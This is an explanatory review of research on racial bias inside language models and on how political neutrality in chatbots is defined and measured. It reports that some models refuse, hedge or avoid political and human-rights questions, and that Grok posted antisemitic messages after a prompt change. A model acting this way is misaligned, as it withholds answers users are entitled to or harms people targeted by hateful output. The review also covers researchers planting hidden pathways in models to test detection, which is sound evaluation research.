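Replacing a white name with a Black one changes the activation by μ on average, which corresponds to a strength of 1. That replacement changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions. By contrast, strength 40 adds a vector at layer 24 that is about 40% as large as the activation, and a model in that state may behave in ways it never would without the added vector.

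*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen even at a strength of 1. Its example is a tiny network that reads four numbers and has three units. Each unit outputs zero when its total is negative, and the network answers "A" if any unit is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two.

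Natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit's totals for these inputs are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it is never active. The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit's total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units remain at zero. The network now outputs "A", as a researcher would have predicted, but through a unit that is never active for natural inputs.

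How often this happens in real models is less clear. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor predictor of this dependence, and on a pronoun task it was worse than chance. Checking that a steered activation looks ordinary is therefore not enough to rule out that the intervention worked through a hidden pathway.

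Liu and Chen's own test reruns the altered model while keeping every unit in later feed-forward blocks within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. It then measures

dependence on unusual activity = (margin before the restriction − margin after it) / typical natural margin

with margins measured in favour of the answer the altered model gave. If steering produces a margin of 4, the restriction lowers it to 1, and the typical margin is 3, the dependence is 1. In models without planted pathways, on average at most 0.2% of successful interventions with a difference in means scored above 1.

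This is reassuring about ordinary mean-difference steering, but Liu and Chen used strengths of no more than 5 and tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are". Their test also rarely detected unusual combinations of units when every unit stayed within its usual range. It caught at most 2.6% of these planted cases, compared with 80 to 94% of those in which single units left their usual range.

The mortgage study partly answers the objection. Steering approved Black applicants towards white names adds a vector of the same length in the opposite direction, and this reversed far fewer approvals. A general disturbance that always produces denials can't explain that contrast. Evidence from hiring also suggests that Gemma-3 12B can use race without amplification. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed its racial gap by removing the difference between the groups along a single direction.

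A full answer to the objection would require steering with random vectors and with the placebo vectors, all scaled to the length of μ. If these reversed as many approvals as μ did, the result would have little to do with race. Liu and Chen's test could show whether the reversals depend on unusual activity in later layers. The most direct evidence would be an ordinary application that moved the activations as far along μ as the steering did and also changed the decision.

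Even if the steering result survived these tests, it wouldn't show that the model suppresses information about race. Information can have no effect on a decision even when nothing blocks it. To show suppression, researchers would have to find the part of the network that blocks the information, switch it off, and see a gap appear between the groups.

It is also unclear whether alignment training is responsible. Gemma's base model approved every application, so it offers no useful comparison. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar split to alignment in their title, *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. But *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), which covers models that also process images, traces the asymmetry it studies to training before alignment.

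### When the model reads "black" as a colour

Alignment training may also have the opposite effect and make a model less likely to represent race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of stereotypes. In an explicit prompt, the model rates how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver". In an implicit one, it matches "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Other prompts use positive and negative traits, or words for guilt and innocence.

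The researchers counted how often the model linked "black" with the negative words. They consider a model unbiased if it almost never agrees with such a link in the explicit test and matches the words at random in the implicit test. The table gives results for the 70B model.

| Test | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
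| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The aligned model rejects the stereotype when asked directly, but reproduces it more often than the base model when matching words. Its implicit score barely changed, at 93.6%, when the prompt stated that the words were colours. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%. They count 50% as unbiased, so this is a bias in the other direction.

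Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To test this in the 8B version, they asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced its activation with one taken from "black" or "white" in the earlier prompts. They then computed

race-blind score = rise in P("color") − rise in P("race")

averaged over the layers from which they took the activations. If the replacement raises the probability of "color" by 0.25 and that of "race" by 0.05, the score is 0.20. A negative score means that the activation represents race more than colour.

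| Words in the implicit prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model represents the ambiguous words much as it represents colours, while the base model hardly distinguishes between their colour and race meanings. Sun and colleagues propose that representing race triggers the restraint a model learns in alignment training, and that a model that doesn't represent race therefore expresses the stereotype.

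If this is right, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts with those from the text "Race: black and white" lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in early layers helped most, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

They also trained the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of the words received answers about race. When they trained only the first 20 layers, the implicit score fell to 42.3% and the explicit score fell from 61.1% to 11.5%. The share of cases in which the model failed to give a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. It rose to about 17% when they trained all the layers or only the last 12.

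These interventions support the explanation but don't prove it. A score of 50% counts as unbiased in the implicit test, so making the model's choices more random can also look like an improvement. Activations taken from a text about colours would have been a useful control. The 8B model is also poorly suited to studying the gap between explicit and implicit bias. Its explicit bias score was 61.1% before the extra training, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so the restraint that the explanation relies on was already weak.

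The implicit answers also may not all be racial stereotypes. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may link the word with guilt because many English expressions that aren't about people make the same link. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This criterion makes sense for judging the effect on readers, but it is less informative about what the model represents.

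### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies used different cues. The names in the mortgage applications were strong cues to race, and the models' activations differed between the groups. Sun and colleagues also found that the aligned model represented race more strongly than the base model did when the prompt contained names. They found race blindness only with words that could also mean colours. The findings about internal states are therefore compatible, although nobody has run both tests on the same model.

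The studies differ on whether representing race is a danger or a safeguard. Tripathy and Buckmann treat the remaining difference as a hidden risk, while Sun and colleagues reduce bias by strengthening the representation of race. Both can be right, since a model needs information about race both to discriminate by it and to recognise and avoid stereotypes. Under Sun and colleagues' explanation, the difference inside Gemma might even help keep its mortgage decisions equal. Removing that difference and repeating the test would show whether it does.

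But representing race doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much a buyer should offer for various products, and varied only the seller's name. The model suggested higher prices for sellers with white names. The researchers measured the gap as

standardised gap = (average for Black names − average for white names) / typical variation within a group

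The gap was −0.59 before the researchers switched off units that were especially influential for prompts with Black names. Choosing these units separately for each product brought the gap to 0.07. Choosing units that mattered across other kinds of request, such as financial decisions and paid services, only reduced it to −0.37. The researchers conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context. Equal mortgage decisions are therefore weak evidence about how the same model will price a purchase or match words.

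## How political neutrality is defined, prompted and measured

Political neutrality has no standard as simple as the rule that a lender should give two identical mortgage applications the same answer. The two sides of a political question want different answers, so developers have to decide what it means to treat them equally. Since 2025, AI companies and researchers have proposed several definitions. All of them judge a model by its outputs, and an answer can meet one definition and fail another.

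### Mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality as serving both sides equally well. The company's researchers tested this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Each pair approached the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on three measures.

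The first measure, even-handedness, is whether both requests get helpful replies with similar depth and evidence. A model scores low if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The second measure is how often a reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
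|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini had the highest score for even-handedness but was one of the two models least likely to mention the other side. Both results are possible because a model can write two equally persuasive essays that each ignore the opposing case. The even-handedness score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer an open question asked without its mirrored version.

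In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots with open questions. Journalists rated 30-word answers to more than two dozen questions, according to Világgazdaság's Hungarian-language report *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80%. Grok's answers were 40% left-leaning, 33% right-leaning and 27% mixed, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, even though 30 words leave little room to do so.

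Anthropic's newest result is higher than those of 2025. Three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness in its October 2026 update, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is run by software, found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the result. In its own test of two of the models, a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of the 36 pairs. This sample is too small to confirm 99%, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

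### A model as the grader

Anthropic checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them, and the six models' average score was about 90%.

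In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. Claude gave failing grades to some pairs in which both sides got a helpful answer but one answer was clearly more persuasive, so it seems to have been the stricter grader on quality. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which grader is used. The graders' overall even-handedness scores still had a correlation of 0.86, which makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own model family.

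### Five kinds of biased behaviour

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
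- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing without a valid reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI's researchers wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so zero is not a realistic target.

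Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones. This might show an asymmetry in the models, but the questions are not closely matched. One liberal question about the border mentions children dying while seeking asylum, and its conservative counterpart calls for using the military against an invasion. Either could be more provocative for reasons unrelated to its political side.

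OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

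Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI lists behaviours it wants to stop but never defines bias. A list can serve as a working definition, but it doesn't show how serious each fault is relative to the others. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer scores on this test. Its election page, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), is mainly about voting information and support for election defenders.

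### Approval from both sides

Neither company's published scores show what people on each side think of the answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, make this the definition. They first discard every answer that another answer could improve on for one side without losing approval from the other. From those that remain, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the answer that minimises

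imbalance = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

They call this point maximum equal approval. Suppose a refusal gets an approval score of 0.30 from both sides, while an answer that gives both sides' arguments gets 0.68 from one side and 0.69 from the other. The refusal is perfectly balanced, but both sides prefer the fuller answer, so the refusal isn't on the frontier and doesn't count as neutral.

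To test the definition, the researchers chose 20 US issues that depend on values, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions on each from Reddit. Five models answered all 200 questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the average approval for each kind of answer, from 0 to 1, and the share of issues on which it came closest to the definition.

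| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
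| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's usual answers were almost as even-handed as the balanced answers, but liberals and conservatives both liked them less, and they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. The other four models' usual answers generally pleased liberals more, but on some issues, such as school vouchers, most models pleased conservatives more.

Approval was slightly lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side, by an average of 0.06 for each group. On abortion, however, conservative approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote that school vouchers don't have two sides because their supporters are simply wrong.

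The definition applies to each question, but the study can test it only for whole issues. Participants rated the 1,600 answers 29,736 times in total, which gives about 19 raters per answer across both sides, too few for a reliable comparison. All the participants were American. The researchers also avoided factual disputes because people can approve of an inaccurate answer. They expect that critics on each side would penalize false claims, but they leave such disputes to later work.

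### Rules from experts

Experts can judge accuracy and framing as well as popularity. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists in fields such as journalism, law and intelligence analysis, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart. A judge first classifies the question, because the right answer depends on its type. If a user asks for one side's argument, providing it is neutral and refusing is a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting. A question about what society should do needs a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. Treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one is also a failure.

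Two experts applied these rules to about 160 answers, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is more informative than raw percentages like Anthropic's because it corrects for chance. The experts agreed less on whether failed answers leaned left or right, at 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. An automated judge then reproduced the experts' final verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that combines how often the judge's verdicts are right with how many of the experts' verdicts it recovers.

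Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own models, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. Their results support a narrower claim, that trained people and an automated judge can apply these rules fairly consistently. They also found that expert guidance made an AI judge much better at assessing the quality of cited sources, but they did not test whether it helps with judging neutrality. They acknowledge that another panel might write different rules.

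### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no definition of political neutrality can fully succeed, because neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully predict an answer's consequences or know a developer's intentions, so neither consequences nor intentions can prove neutrality. They also argue that models learn from biased data, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

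These arguments are strongest against neutrality defined as the complete absence of bias. They are weaker against a limited standard, such as equal help for both sides, because its supporters can admit that it rests on values like fairness. Fisher and colleagues take a similar position and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer |
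| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering directly |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling the answer's bias |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias |
| One system | System transparency | Disclosing the system's biases |
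| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering models with different leanings |

Each approach has a drawback. Refusal is safe and easy to understand but unhelpful, and presenting all views can overwhelm a reader or lend credibility to weak claims. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label how older models answered, though people checking a sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. By these labels, GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hedged or avoided most questions about universal human rights, where the researchers had wanted a direct answer.

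### One question under each definition

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The table below applies the published rules to four possible replies. The verdicts are inferences, not test results.

| Reply | Anthropic's pairs | OpenAI's five faults | Balanced approval | Expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Fails on refusals | Fails | Fails if a fuller answer pleases both sides more | Fails |
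| Gives a paragraph for each side | Passes | Passes | Likely to pass | Passes |
| Argues for whichever side the user seems to favour | Can pass on even-handedness | Fails for amplifying the user's slant | Fails | Fails |
| Writes an essay for a higher wage, because the user asked for one | Passes if the opposite essay is as good | Passes if it doesn't present the view as the model's own | Probably fails | Passes |

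Fisher and colleagues treat the refusal as an acceptable approximation of neutrality. It would also pass a test that measured only slant, as Stray and colleagues point out. The third reply is what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, but OpenAI counts the same behaviour as bias. An audit that used only mirrored requests might miss this behaviour, because the replies to both sides would be equally flattering.

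Even the two-paragraph reply would be false equivalence under the expert rules if one paragraph relied on a weak claim about jobs and the other on solid research. Readers on both sides might still approve of it.

### What instructions achieve

Anthropic tells Claude in its system prompt to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to prefer neutral terms, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic says this is "not a foolproof method" but can make a substantial difference. It doesn't report how the models score without the prompt. Since early 2024, it has also trained models to have traits such as discussing politics objectively, so the published scores combine the effects of training and prompting. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, so the comparison with other companies' models isn't quite equal.

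Stray and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of GPT-5.4 with and without instructions to write a paragraph for each side. With the instructions, its approval rose from 0.60 to 0.68 among conservatives and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 among liberals. These instructions specified the form of the answer, unlike the anti-bias instructions in the hiring tests.

Short instructions can also have unintended effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to follow the tone of hateful posts, and that the underlying language model had not changed. xAI had also recently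 instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line the same week.

None of these instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, and it is hard to say which mattered most without a test that varies them one at a time. The Decoder instead attributes Grok's racist and antisemitic statements to xAI's neglect of safety guidelines and to users who provoked them. The instructions could also have contributed, since an instruction to match a user's tone makes provocation more effective.

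### The US government's definition

Also in July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Fortune (2025) reports that the order bars systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. The order sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

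This last rule depends on intent, so a political lean that no developer planned might not break it. Fisher and colleagues' objection applies because an agency cannot observe a developer's intentions. The exception for judgments that users can see resembles Fisher and colleagues' idea of transparency, which allows a model to be biased if the bias is disclosed.

In October 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to include the two principles in their contracts for language models. In June 2026, Világgazdaság still presented the order as current policy.

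### No link yet to internal states

None of these definitions has been tied to an internal measurement, such as a model's activations. Their proponents examined only what models wrote, how people or other models rated it, or what developers intended. Research on partisan directions inside models, meanwhile, hasn't used these definitions. Tam compared scores along such a direction with texts that simply looked balanced to her.

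Stray and colleagues have released their 1,600 answers with ratings from both political sides. Researchers could run these answers through an open model, score the activations along its partisan direction, and check whether the scores predict which side approves more. If they do, the score at which both sides approve equally would be a candidate for the neutral point that Tam's axis lacks. Researchers could also use the mirrored requests Anthropic has released to compare an open model's internal scores on the two halves of each pair, with and without an instruction to be even-handed.
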